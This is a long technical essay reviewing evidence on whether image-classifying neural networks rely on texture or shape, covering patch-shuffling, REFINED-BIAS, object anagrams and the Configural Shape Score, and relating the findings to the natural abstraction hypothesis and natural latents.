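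Shuffling squares adds straight lines where the squares meet, and these lines could confuse a network on their own. To check, Burgert and colleagues copied the lines from shuffled pictures onto unshuffled ones. With an 8 by 8 grid, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 54.0% on pictures with only the lines and 6.9% on shuffled pictures, so the lines accounted for about half of the loss. With a 4 by 4 grid, the scores were 80.9% and 54.8%. The lines also interrupt contours, so some of their effect may come from real damage to shape. The researchers did not run this control on the 6 by 6 grid used in the main test, but the lines probably account for a good deal of the drop to 27.6% there as well.

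The improvement from modern training might also have little to do with shape. The modern recipe includes CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, and random erasing, which blanks out a rectangle. A network trained this way is therefore trained on many images with fragments and abrupt straight edges. The researchers mention this kind of similarity between training and test images as a limitation.

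Practice with straight edges probably doesn't explain the modern ResNet-50's advantage on the 8 by 8 grid. In the control with only the grid lines, the modern model scored 55.4%, almost the same as the ordinary one. When the squares were moved, the modern model scored 34.4% and the ordinary one 6.9%. Practice at recognising isolated fragments could still explain this difference. The modern recipe also ran for 600 passes through the training set instead of 100, and used a different loss function and optimiser, so the improvement can't be attributed to augmentation alone.

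According to the appendix, the networks trained from scratch, including the "ordinary" ResNet-50, used crops of at least 30% of the photograph, whereas the standard minimum is 8%. Hermann and colleagues found that larger crops raise shape bias, so this ResNet-50 may have relied on texture a little less than the one in the 2018 study.

### When a bottle counts as texture

Part of the disagreement is over what the word "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues count a row of bottles as texture, even though each bottle is a local shape. If a network labels an airplane covered in small clock faces as "clock", that answer counts as texture in the 2018 experiment, but Burgert and colleagues would say the network recognised a local shape.

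The 2018 claim was also narrower than the phrase "texture bias" suggests, namely that "object textures are more important than global object shapes" for these networks. The suppression results don't contradict this. The ordinary ResNet-50 kept 79.5% of its accuracy with texture weakened and 83.2% with global shape disrupted. Weakening texture therefore did slightly more harm, even though the filter removed only about half of the texture.

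But a single ear in a photograph of a cat is not texture on the 2018 definition either, because its statistics are not the same from place to place. The two studies do suggest different answers to the factual question of whether networks recognise cats mainly by fur or by ears. If ResNet-50 relied only on stationary texture, shuffling the squares should have reduced its accuracy little beyond the effect of the cuts. Its accuracy fell much more than the grid lines alone can explain, so it must also use contours or patterns that extend beyond a single square.

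The two experiments also measure different things. In the earlier toy example, texture was right 95% of the time and shape 90%, and the network followed texture whenever they conflicted. Without texture, that network could still use shape and get 90% right, about 95% of its original accuracy. High accuracy without texture is therefore compatible with a strong preference for texture when the two conflict. The title of Burgert and colleagues' paper, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, goes somewhat beyond what the experiments can show. They do show that ResNet-50 depends on intact local contours more than the 2018 account led many people to expect.

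Neither experiment isolates configural shape. Shuffling the large squares rearranges the parts but also cuts through some of them. A cleaner test would change only the arrangement of the parts, as object anagrams do.

### Separate pictures for shape and texture

Kim and colleagues call their replacement REFINED-BIAS. Each test picture contains only one cue, shape or texture, so neither can obscure the other. It uses 6,000 source photographs in 20 categories. The researchers chose ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries, cheetahs and dishrags.

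A program makes each shape picture by finding the object, blurring its interior to suppress the surface pattern, and drawing the remaining inner contours and outline as white lines on black. It makes each texture picture by cutting patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from its boundary, and rearranging them so that no part of the object's form remains and no grid is visible. The researchers then removed pictures that had come out badly, but they got similar results when they repeated the main analyses without this step.

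People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80. With all 1,000 classes as possible answers, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet averaged 46% on the shapes and 63% on the textures. Their scores on the cue-conflict images were much lower, at 4% for shape and 21% for texture.

The score uses the rank of the correct label among all 1,000 classes. If the label comes first, the picture scores 1. If it comes second, the picture scores 1/2, and if it comes hundredth, 1/100. The average over all the shape pictures is the network's shape sensitivity:

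shape sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ 1/r_i

where r_i is the rank of the correct label for picture i and N is the number of pictures. Texture sensitivity works the same way, and

texture preference = texture sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

For example, if the correct label ranks first, second and fourth on three shape pictures, shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58. If it ranks first, fifth and tenth on three texture pictures, texture sensitivity is (1 + 0.2 + 0.1)/3 = 0.43. The texture preference is 0.43/(0.58 + 0.43), or about 0.43, so this network slightly favours shape. The researchers also report the two sensitivities, because the ratio doesn't show how large they are.

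On this test, they report a texture preference of 0.49 for the ordinary ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Their appendix gives sensitivities of 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, which work out to a texture preference of 0.50, so by either figure the network is almost exactly balanced between shape and texture.

The test can detect a strong preference for texture. BagNets, which classify pictures from small patches alone, have texture preferences of 0.93 with 9-pixel patches and 0.77 with 33-pixel patches (calculated from the same appendix). AlexNet has a higher shape bias than VGG-16 on cue-conflict images, but on the new pictures it also has a higher texture preference, 0.61 against 0.55. Some of the differences between architectures in the older results may therefore depend on the test.

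The near-balance in ResNet-50 is harder to interpret. The shape pictures show objects with distinctive shapes and the texture pictures show objects with distinctive textures, so both tasks are favourable cases by design. A network that can identify an hourglass from its contours and a strawberry from its surface has learned to use both cues, but this doesn't show which it would follow for a cat, which might be identified by either. Kim and colleagues argue that testing each cue on its own is a sounder way to measure preference, because a network can't prefer a cue it fails to recognise. That is true, but a network that recognises both cues can still ignore one when they appear together.

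### Five kinds of training, two tests

Kim and colleagues checked their test on their 32 ResNet-50s, a baseline and 31 others that each added a training strategy. They predicted how each strategy should affect shape preference, then used t-tests to compare each group with the baseline. They counted a difference as significant if the p-value was below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time if the strategy had no effect.

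| Training strategy | Networks | Predicted shift | Cue-conflict images | REFINED-BIAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blending pictures or masking parts of them | 8 | Shape | Texture (p = 0.0003) | Shape (p = 0.002) |
| Distorting texture | 5 | Shape | Shape (p = 0.003) | Shape (p = 0.010) |
| Conflicting cues, including stylized pictures | 3 | Shape | Not significant (p = 0.181) | Shape (p = 0.018) |
| Contrastive learning (matching altered copies) | 3 | Shape | Not significant (p = 0.684) | Shape (p = 0.009) |
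| Adversarial training | 12 | Neither | Shape (p = 0.00005) | Not significant (p = 0.489) |

The REFINED-BIAS results matched all five predictions, while the cue-conflict results matched only one. The two tests disagreed most clearly on the networks trained on blended and masked pictures. All eight had a lower shape preference than the baseline on the cue-conflict images, by up to about 4 points, but a higher one on REFINED-BIAS.

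The shape preference ratio can be misleading, as adversarial training shows. In one adversarially trained network, shape preference on the cue-conflict images rose from 0.22 to 0.74, but on the new test its shape sensitivity fell from 0.56 to 0.43 and its texture sensitivity from 0.57 to 0.50. The network had become worse at recognising both cues in pure form, which is evidence against the idea that it had learned to use shape.

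The new preference score is also a ratio, so it can hide a similar problem. The separate sensitivities show that contrastive learning with SimCLR raised shape sensitivity by only 0.02 but lowered texture sensitivity by 0.14, so most of the apparent shift towards shape came from lower texture sensitivity.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Two of the groups contain only three networks, and the comparison is with a single baseline network, which might have scored differently with other random starting weights. The researchers also made the predictions themselves, and these are open to question. For instance, they predicted that adversarial training would leave the balance of cues unchanged, but resisting tiny pixel changes might well require a network to use less fine texture.

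The results also depend on the categories. When Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with categories that lack a distinctive shape or texture, none of the four strategies expected to favour shape had a significant effect, but adversarial training did (p = 0.006). They take this to mean that a reliable test needs distinctive categories. It could equally mean that the effects are limited to distinctive categories, which would make it hard to draw conclusions about ImageNet as a whole.

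The critics of the 2018 test also disagree with one another. Kim and colleagues applied the same comparison to the tests by Tartaglini and colleagues and by Burgert and colleagues. For networks trained on conflicting cues, the Tartaglini test detected no significant shift, while the Burgert test detected a shift towards texture. The Burgert test was designed to report the loss from each alteration separately, so combining its results into a single preference may not represent them entirely fairly. Even so, three tests presented as improvements on the cue-conflict images gave three different results for the training meant to produce a shape bias.

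### Texture in ordinary photographs

Some evidence supports the texture finding without using images whose shape and texture were made to conflict. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, looked for texture bias in real photographs. They began with 362,880 generated pictures of 56 textures, such as "grid", "hairy" and "waffled", and recorded which ImageNet class a ResNet-50 gave each one. The network tended to label grids "window screen" and waffled surfaces "waffle iron". They used these labels to build a table of how strongly the network associates each texture with each class.

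They then used the table to assign a texture to each photograph in the ImageNet validation set. They chose the texture whose row was most similar to the probabilities the network gave that photograph across all classes. The dominant texture of a class is the one assigned to the most photographs in that class.

Hoak and colleagues found that eight networks were up to 67 percentage points more accurate on photographs with the dominant texture for their class than on other photographs. More than 90% of the unusually hard photographs in ImageNet-A had a texture other than the dominant one for their true class. They conclude that confident, accurate answers require the right texture and that texture bias explains the errors on ImageNet-A.

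However, the method identifies a photograph's texture from the network's own output. If a network labels a photograph of a dragonfly "honeycomb", its probabilities are concentrated on "honeycomb", so the closest row will be that of a texture the network also labels "honeycomb". The method would assign this texture even if the network had responded to a six-sided outline. Misclassified photographs will therefore tend to count as having the wrong texture, whatever caused the error, and the 67-point gap could arise without any texture bias.

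The ImageNet-A result has the same problem, because ImageNet-A consists of photographs that classifiers get wrong. With 56 textures for 1,000 classes, about 18 classes share each texture on average. If a network picked a wrong class at random, that class would have a different texture about 98% of the time. A mismatch in more than 90% of the photographs is therefore roughly what we would expect from errors of any kind.

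Hoak and colleagues checked their method against human judgement by having ten graduate students each choose the best of four textures for 200 validation photographs. The students agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Agreement was over 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". So the assigned textures are often present in the photographs. But a ResNet-50 classifies about three-quarters of the validation photographs correctly, and a photograph it correctly labels "waffle iron" is likely to show a waffled surface anyway. A more informative test would have people label the textures in misclassified photographs without using the network's answers.

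The first part of the study doesn't have this circularity. ResNet-50 classified more than 25,000 of the texture pictures (about 7%) with over 96% confidence, although it had never trained on them and most show no object. Texture alone can therefore be enough for a confident answer, as the BagNets had already suggested. This is compatible with the large losses that Burgert and colleagues found when they disrupted local shape. A network can respond strongly to a honeycomb pattern by itself and still need the ears and eyes to recognise most photographs of cats.

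## Object anagrams: the same patches in two arrangements

Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested whether 86 networks use the arrangement of an object's parts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* describes their object anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square patches in different orders. In one pair, the patches show a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other. The team found that several ways of raising shape bias hardly help a network recognise both objects in a pair.

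### How one set of patches makes two animals

The pictures come from a diffusion model, a network trained to estimate the random noise in a noisy picture, given a text description of the picture. To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise the model estimates, until a picture that fits the text appears.

Geng, Park and Owens (2023), in *Visual Anagrams*, worked out how to make one picture fit two descriptions. At each step, the program also makes a copy of the unfinished picture with its patches rearranged. The model estimates the noise in the original as if it showed a wolf, and the noise in the copy as if it showed an elephant. The program then puts the patches of the elephant estimate back in their original places and averages the two estimates:

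noise = ½ × [ wolf estimate(x) + R⁻¹( elephant estimate( R(x) ) ) ]

Here x is the unfinished picture, R rearranges the patches and R⁻¹ undoes this. Every step therefore pushes the same patches towards a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other. The same mark often depicts two different things. In a three-way illusion by Geng and colleagues, a teddy bear's nose is also a rabbit's eye.

Rearranging works because the noise in each pixel is independent of the others, so moving it doesn't change the noise's statistics. When Geng and colleagues rescaled the pixels' brightness instead, the noise no longer had the strength the model was trained on, and the pictures came out spotted.

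Doshi's team divided pictures of 256 by 256 pixels into a 4 by 4 grid, so each patch is 64 pixels wide. The nine animals are bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. In every description, they requested a painting in plain black paint on a grey background, so that the surface would give little hint of the species. There are 72 pairs, one for each ordered choice of two different animals (9 × 8).

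A classifier that scores each patch separately and adds up the scores gets the same total for both pictures, so it gives both the same answer and can be right about only one. But the joins between patches differ, and a network might use small features there. BagNets, which use only small windows of the picture, got 2, 1 and 4 of the 72 pairs right with windows of 9, 17 and 33 pixels, so small features at the joins are not enough.

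The BagNet check only covers features up to 33 pixels wide, about half the width of a patch. A network could still recognise a head formed by two or three neighbouring patches without using the rest of the animal. The network therefore has to combine patches to solve an anagram, but it doesn't necessarily have to use the arrangement of all of them.

### The Configural Shape Score

The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a network classifies both pictures correctly:

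CSS = (1/N) × Σ b_i

where N is the number of pairs, and b_i is 1 if both pictures in pair i get the right label and 0 otherwise. Someone guessing among nine animals would get both right with probability 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or 1.2%, which is less than one pair in 72.

Scoring pairs rather than single pictures prevents a network that ignores the order of the patches from getting credit. If the patches of one pair looked slightly more like wolf than elephant, such a network would answer "wolf" both times and score 50% on single pictures but 0% on the pair. Pair scoring also widens the gaps between networks. If errors on the two pictures were independent, a network that got 49% of single pictures right would score 24% on pairs, and one that got 88% right would score 77%.

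Unlike shape bias, this score can't rise just because a network gives fewer texture answers, since it isn't a ratio of shape answers to texture answers.

For comparison, people saw each of the 144 pictures for 750 milliseconds, then saw half a second of visual noise, and then picked one of nine icons. The best networks came close to the human score.

### Equal accuracy, unequal scores

The 86 networks' scores ranged from almost no correct pairs to near-human performance. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.67%. DINOv2-B/14, a transformer trained without labels, scored 61.11%, and EVA-CLIP G/14, a large transformer trained with captions, scored 77.78%.

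ImageNet accuracy doesn't explain the spread in anagram scores. A ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer trained on labels, has an ImageNet accuracy of 76.35% and scored 23.61% on the anagrams (17 pairs). A SigLIP network with the same basic design, trained to match pictures with captions, has an accuracy of 74.96% and scored 77.78% (56 pairs).

However, the two networks also trained on different pictures. Captioned pictures from the web probably include many paintings, whereas ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, so SigLIP may just be better at recognizing painted objects. SigLIP also answered by comparing each picture with text descriptions of the categories, while the ViT-B/16 answered through its ImageNet classes. The comparison therefore doesn't show that captions caused the difference, though it does show that ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of sensitivity to configural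 shape.

Doshi and colleagues think the cause is training that ties parts of a picture to the whole. In DINOv2, a "student" network gets small crops of a picture and has to match the output of a "teacher" network that gets larger ones. This explanation is a little surprising, since random crops push networks trained on labels towards texture. It is also untested, and the same objective could have the opposite effect, because a student that can infer the whole cat from a piece of its flank doesn't need to know how the parts are arranged.

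Models trained on labels can also score much higher than 23.61%. The team tested five versions of ViT-B/16 that encode the tiles' positions relative to one another, either instead of or in addition to each tile's absolute position, which is what the model usually encodes. One scored 38.89%, and the other four scored between 48.61% and 52.77%. If the versions were otherwise trained alike, changing how the network represents position was enough to double its score, without captions or a new objective.

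### More shape bias, hardly more configural shape

The most important result for the texture debate is that three methods raised shape bias substantially but improved the Configural Shape Score little or not at all. The first is training on stylized pictures, tested in AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The second is adversarial training, tested in ten ResNet-50s trained against increasingly strong attacks. The third is sparse activation, which keeps only the most active units in each layer and sets the rest to zero.

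The team measured shape bias with a formula that also takes accuracy into account:

corrected shape bias = √(shape bias × shape match)

The correction gives a score of 15% for the ordinary ResNet-50 of Hermann and colleagues, which has a shape bias of 19.5% and a shape match of 11.7%. Corrected figures are therefore not comparable with those from earlier experiments. The correction also only partly solves the old problem. If that network's texture answers fell until they equalled its shape answers, its corrected score would rise from 15% to 24% even though it recognised no more shapes.

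Paint is a possible confound here too, but it should have helped the stylized networks, which trained on pictures with the brushwork of paintings. They still gained little, which makes the result more convincing. However, 72 pairs are too few to detect a small gain. Each pair counts for 1.4 percentage points, and a score of 20% could easily shift by 5 points depending on which pairs happened to be chosen.

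This is likely because Stylized-ImageNet makes texture useless but leaves local parts useful. An owl's eye is still an eye after repainting, so a network that can no longer rely on feathers can switch to eyes and beaks, and the training objective doesn't require it to use their arrangement. The cue-conflict score doesn't distinguish learning to ignore texture from learning to use arrangement. A stylized ResNet-50 also did poorly on IllusionBench, which is consistent with this explanation.

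Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) had reached this conclusion earlier with a different test, in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*. They made two scrambled versions of each of 2,400 ImageNet photographs, using the Gram matrices of Gatys and colleagues to keep the texture but not the layout. The task is to pick the odd one out of the three pictures, and the correct answer is the intact photograph. A network's choice is the picture whose final-layer responses differ most from those of the other two. Guessing gives 33%. People got 85.5% right and an ordinary ResNet-50 got 69.4%, but the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained only on stylized pictures got 52.6%.

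Wen and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 with extra stylized photographs, which kept their usual labels, and scrambled photographs, which counted as 1,000 additional classes. The network therefore had to tell an owl from a scrambled owl.

| Extra training pictures | Odd one out (%) | Stylized ImageNet top-1 (%) | ImageNet top-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 26.1 | 76.1 |
| Stylized | 73.3 | 52.2 | 78.1 |
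| Scrambled | 98.6 | 24.9 | 77.7 |
| Both | 98.7 | 52.2 | 77.8 |

Each kind of training improved performance on its matching test and did little for the other, and combining them preserved both gains. This is good evidence that the two abilities are separate. The results are weaker evidence that the network trained on scrambled pictures recognises owls by the arrangement of their parts, because its training task was nearly the same as the test and it may have learned to detect traces of the scrambling program.

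The two tests lead to different conclusions about masked autoencoders, transformers that learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures. One masked autoencoder scored 93.7% on the odd-one-out test, higher than people did, but Doshi and colleagues consider this kind of training insufficient by itself for configural shape. Both could be right, because a network only needs responses that change when the layout does to find the odd one out, whereas it must name the animal that the layout shows to solve an anagram.

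Still, the corrected shape bias and the Configural Shape Score correlate at 0.64 across all 86 networks, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. This may be because the large modern networks are better at most things. The correlation does not extend to the methods designed to raise shape bias.

### Blanking out the background

Changing only the test images can raise a network's shape bias. When Doshi and colleagues tested their 86 networks on cue-conflict images with blank backgrounds, like those of Tartaglini and colleagues, the corrected shape bias rose consistently and substantially. For networks trained on ordinary photographs, blanking the background raised it about as much as stylized training did on the standard images.

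The networks had the same weights in both tests, so they can't have learned anything about shape in between. The sharper outlines may explain some of the rise, but a score meant to measure a network's use of shape shouldn't depend this much on what surrounds the object. The score can evidently rise as much as it does after stylized training without the network gaining any new ability.

### Which tiles have to exchange information

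To find out how a network computes the arrangement of an image's parts, the team interfered with attention in DINOv2-B/14. This network cuts a picture into 256 tiles, each 14 pixels wide, and applies attention in a series of blocks. A class token, an extra list of numbers, collects information from all the tiles for the final answer.

The team restricted attention in one block at a time. In one condition, each tile could attend only to tiles within one or two steps, counting steps sideways and up or down. In the other, it could attend only to tiles further away. The class token's attention was unrestricted in both conditions. The team then measured how much the class token changed and how many anagram pairs the network still got right.

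Restricting tiles to their neighbours did serious damage in the middle blocks and much less in the early and late ones. Cutting off the neighbours made little or no difference in any block. The low-scoring ViT-B/16 depended less on distant tiles. The team conclude that DINOv2 computes configural shape in its middle blocks, through links between tiles more than two steps apart.

The comparison between near and far tiles is uneven, though, because at most 13 tiles lie within two steps, counting the tile itself. Restricting a tile to its neighbours therefore removes about 95% of its connections, while cutting off the neighbours removes about 5%. Removing 95% of the connections at random might do as much damage as restricting tiles to their neighbours. Some "long-range" connections may also stay within a single anagram patch, since a patch is more than four tiles wide and these connections can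 be as short as three steps.

The evidence about the middle blocks is stronger because the restriction removed the same number of connections at every depth. The team also blocked distant connections in all blocks before or after a given point, in four sizes of DINOv2, and again found the largest effect in the middle.

Comparing a network's responses to different pictures gives a similar result, and this method also works for networks without attention. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, two pictures with the same patches produced more similar responses than two pictures of the same animal. This reversed in the later layers, and by the end, sharing patches made no difference. In ResNet-50, shared patches mattered more than a shared animal in every layer.

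The conference abstract *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) adds that high-scoring networks retain information about each tile's position in their deeper layers, while distant tiles increasingly influence what each tile represents. Wen and colleagues had independently found part of this. They trained a small network to predict a tile's position from a model's responses to it, and this became harder with depth, especially in transformers trained on labels. Losing this information would make it hard for a network to use the position of parts such as ears.

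### Paintings of nine animals

All the anagrams are animal paintings generated by one diffusion model, so they cover only arrangements that this model can draw. They include no artefacts, such as chairs or bicycles, although Qiu and colleagues found that contours matter more for artefacts than for animals. The anagram team acknowledge that the black paint might be unfamiliar to the networks, but point out that even low-scoring networks can classify single anagram pictures. This only partly answers the objection, since a network that handles paint badly could still get one picture of a pair right.

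The small number of pairs matters less for the overall ranking. The team made a second set of 1,440 pairs, and the scores of the 86 networks on the two sets correlated at 0.99. But the larger set has the same animals and paint, so it doesn't show that the ranking would hold for other pictures.

The score does predict some results on other pictures. It correlated at 0.81 with accuracy on noisy photographs, compared with 0.62 for the corrected shape bias, and at 0.76 with a preference for the object over the background, compared with 0.32. However, these networks differ in design, training pictures and objective, and Gavrikov and Keuper found that many such correlations disappear when the design stays fixed. Repeating the anagram test on their 48 ResNet-50s would help check whether these do too.

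Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the anagram study. The closest later work is *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), which covers 25 transformers trained with labels, captions or neither. For many of these networks, simple classifiers trained on their responses did well on both texturized and natural pictures. The paper presents this as evidence that the networks use shape. But such a classifier can succeed with local contours, so the result doesn't show whether the networks use arrangement.

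## What the findings mean for the natural abstraction hypothesis

The ViT-B/16 and SigLIP networks in the anagram test had similar accuracy on ImageNet but very different accuracy on the anagrams. Either they have different abstractions of an elephant, or they have the same one and detect it differently. We need a more exact statement of the natural abstraction hypothesis to tell which of these would count against it.

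*Natural Abstractions*, the review by Lang, Chan and Jenner, splits the natural abstraction hypothesis into two claims that people sometimes conflate. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that these abstractions are functions of information that many parts of a system carry. For example, you could work out how fast a gear is turning from the average motion of the atoms in any small patch of it, but not the velocity of a particular atom on the far side.

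The experiments on classifiers are mainly relevant to universality. The claim about redundant information is useful because it gives a way to ask, without testing any network, whether texture or shape should be a natural abstraction.

### Mediation and redundancy

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a formal version of the hypothesis. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about some observable variables X_1, …, X_n, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Alice's latent, Λ, is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

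Mediation requires the observables to be independent of one another once Λ is known:

P(X_1, …, X_n | Λ) = P(X_1 | Λ) × … × P(X_n | Λ)

Λ accounts for everything the observables have in common. For example, someone who knows the temperature of a gas at equilibrium can learn almost nothing more about the detailed state of one region from the detailed state of a distant one.

Redundancy requires each observable to determine Λ by itself:

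Λ = f_i(X_i) for every i

A thermometer in any part of the gas gives the same temperature. Since real cases are rarely exact, Wentworth and Lorell also allow a small error ε:

H(Λ | X_i) ≤ ε for every i

H(Λ | X_i) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after observing X_i, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit.

Their main theorem is that any latent that meets the mediation condition determines any latent that meets the redundancy condition. The intuition is that if X_1 and X_2 both carry a piece of information, it must have passed through whatever connects them. They illustrate this with two batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin, whose bias is unknown. The batches are independent given the bias. They nearly always have the same median (the same side comes up more often in both), so seeing one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the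 other. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent of Bob's that meets the mediation condition. Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X_1 itself as his latent, which meets the condition because X_1 and X_2 are trivially independent once X_1 is known. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must then be a function of X_1 and, by the same reasoning, of X_2, which is the redundancy condition.

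*Calculating natural latents via resampling* calls this condition strong redundancy. A weaker condition, from earlier posts, requires only that all the observables but one give nearly the same information about Λ as the full set. The difference can be large. In a test with 24 noisy measurements of one quantity, a single measurement lacked 2.14 bits of the information in the full set, while 23 measurements lacked only 0.03. The usual remedy is to group the observables into two or three chunks, each with enough data to determine the latent.

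### Texture and shape over image patches

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with small patches from a picture of a bike. The bike's colour is redundant to the extent that any one patch is enough to identify it. They do not discuss texture bias, but their example extends to it. Texture, as Geirhos and colleagues use the term, has the same statistics in every window, so it is redundant across patches almost by definition.

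A toy model with invented numbers makes it possible to check both conditions. Suppose a picture of an animal has 16 patches. The animal has the texture of a cat or an elephant and the shape of a cat or an elephant, and all four combinations are equally likely. Every patch shows the texture clearly. Each patch also has a bit of contour that hints at the shape, and the hint is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. After seeing one patch, an observer is still uncertain about the shape by

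−0.8 × log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits

The table shows how uncertain an observer remains about each candidate latent after seeing some of the patches. The last column tests mediation by measuring how much information one patch still shares with the other 15 once the observer knows the latent.

| Candidate latent | After one patch (bits) | After 8 patches (bits) | After 15 patches (bits) | Still shared between patches (bits) |
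|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Shape | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Texture and shape | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0 |

If a natural latent must be recoverable from any single patch, then neither texture, shape, nor the pair of them is one. Texture meets this redundancy condition but fails mediation, because the patches still share some information about the shape once the texture is known. Shape fails both conditions. The pair passes mediation, since it accounts for everything the patches share, but it fails redundancy because no single patch determines the shape.

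If all the patches but one have to be enough to determine the latent, texture and shape together come very close to meeting both conditions. Each still fails by itself, because it leaves out something that the patches share. So in this example the theory gives no reason to prefer shape to texture, and the most natural summary of the picture includes both. The theorem also implies that any latent that fully explains how the patches are related must determine the texture, so an agent that modelled such pictures completely would have to include the fur in its model.

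Grouping the patches into two halves gives an intermediate result of 0.11 bits, but in a real picture the result would depend on how the patches were divided. Taking every other patch, as on a chessboard, samples the animal's whole outline, while the left half of the picture may show only the hindquarters.

In real photographs, patches also share lighting, and a stripe can run from one patch into the next, so some dependence between patches remains even after accounting for texture and shape. The cat's fur can't be inferred with certainty from a patch of sofa. A real animal's shape also includes its pose, which the other patches may not fully show if the missing one contains a raised paw.

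The toy model includes a large share of cats with elephant skin, unlike ordinary photographs. If texture and shape always matched, one patch of fur would also reveal the shape, and the remaining hints would be independent given either cue. Every entry in the table would then be zero. Texture and shape would both be exact natural latents, and they would be the same latent.

If texture and shape always match in a set of photographs, an agent that identified cats by fur and one that identified them by outline could translate each other's latents perfectly on those photographs. The theorem does not guarantee this for a picture of a cat with elephant skin, because such a picture has zero probability under that assumption. A cue-conflict experiment measures how a network extends its concepts to such pictures, so its results can't refute the theorem. They can still count against the universality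 hypothesis, which is about the abstractions that learners actually use.

### Photographs of one object

The answer changes if the observables are whole photographs rather than patches. Suppose someone photographs a teapot ten times from the same side, each time in a different light and with a new covering, such as paint, foil or cloth. Any one photograph is enough to determine the shape. Given the shape, the photographs are independent, because the light and covering were chosen independently each time. Shape therefore meets both conditions, even with strong redundancy.

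The teapot's surface doesn't qualify as a natural abstraction, because a photograph of the teapot in foil doesn't help predict what will cover it in the next one. The shape combined with a list of all the coverings doesn't qualify either. It still meets the mediation condition, but no single photograph is enough to work out the whole list.

Now suppose that only the light changes across ten photographs of one cat. Every photograph shows the outline and the fur, so the natural latent consists of both. Given the outline alone, the photographs would still be correlated because they show the same fur.

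For a labelled training set, one could also treat the picture and its label as the two variables. If the picture determines the label, the label is an exact natural latent. This is because it is a function of either variable, and the picture and the label are trivially independent once the label is known.

| Observables | Natural latent |
|---|---|
| Patches, any one enough | None of the three candidates |
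| Patches, all but one enough | Texture and shape together, approximately |
| Photographs of one object, light varies | Texture and shape together |
| Photographs of one object, light and surface vary | Shape |
| A picture and its label | The class |

The last row gives only weak support to the reply that two networks with different biases have both learned "cat", because meaningless names assigned at random to each photograph would pass the same test.

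Augmentation is a bit like choosing between the other rows. Random crops resemble the single patches, and repainting or recolouring resembles the teapot's changing coverings. The content and style theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues makes much the same connection exact for training without labels. The connection is only an analogy when training uses labels, but it correctly predicts the direction of the effect for both crops and colour distortion.

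### The choice of variables

This dependence on the observables is a known problem for the theory. *Natural Abstractions* objects that every definition of a natural abstraction available at the time required dividing the system into variables first. It gives the example of two particles that are always on the same side of some point, so that the position of one carries information about the position of the other. Describing the same particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them removes this redundant information. Physicists often use both descriptions.

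The same issue comes up in the discussion of *Natural latents the math*. One commenter imagines taking a donut from each of three boxes. All three boxes have the same ratio of big to small donuts, but only two have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate, so it isn't clear whether the three donuts have a natural latent. Another commenter suggests treating each donut's size and flavour separately, which leaves a natural latent for the sizes.

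The toy pictures allow a similar split. If each patch counts as two variables, a surface and a bit of contour, then texture is an exact natural latent of the surfaces. Shape is an approximate natural latent of the contours, but only if the definition requires all the contours but one to be enough to determine it. This is probably the most intuitive description, because it makes fur and outline separate abstractions. But it assumes that distinction, which one might have hoped to derive from the theory. The commenter who proposed the split also concedes that one could find something like it for almost any collection of variables, even unrelated ones, so the theory would need a further test of which splits are useful.

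One reply in the same discussion is that the world supplies the division. Causes act locally in space and time, and an agent's sensors are also local, so there is a natural way to cut the world into small regions. This rules out many strange choices of variables, but it doesn't seem to settle the choice between patches and photographs, because a patch is local in space and a glimpse of a whole teapot is local in time. The commenter accepts that agents have some freedom in how large to make the regions, and in which directions, but expects locality to settle most of what matters. For texture and shape, the answer seems to depend on the size and direction of the regions, which locality leaves open.

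Wentworth's earlier account, which defines an abstraction as the information that remains relevant far away, is no more decisive. An observer one metre from a cat can see its fur. At fifty metres the individual hairs are no longer visible but the outline may still be clear, and at five kilometres the observer can't see the cat at all. Distance therefore favours shape only over a middle range. Lang, Chan and Jenner make a similar point about the gear, whose rotation matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. The early theorems concern the limit of infinite distance, while most useful concepts apply at a particular scale.

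### Does texture bias count against convergence?

Texture bias has come up in online discussion of the hypothesis as an apparent case of networks learning a different abstraction than people do. One reply is that people learn from moving, three-dimensional scenes, while classifiers learn from still pictures.

How much the bias counts against universality depends on which part of universality one has in mind. *Natural Abstractions* divides it into four claims:

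- Most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions.
- These abstractions are roughly discrete, so that they do not blend smoothly into one another.
- General cognitive systems can learn all of them.
- Both people and machine-learning models use them.

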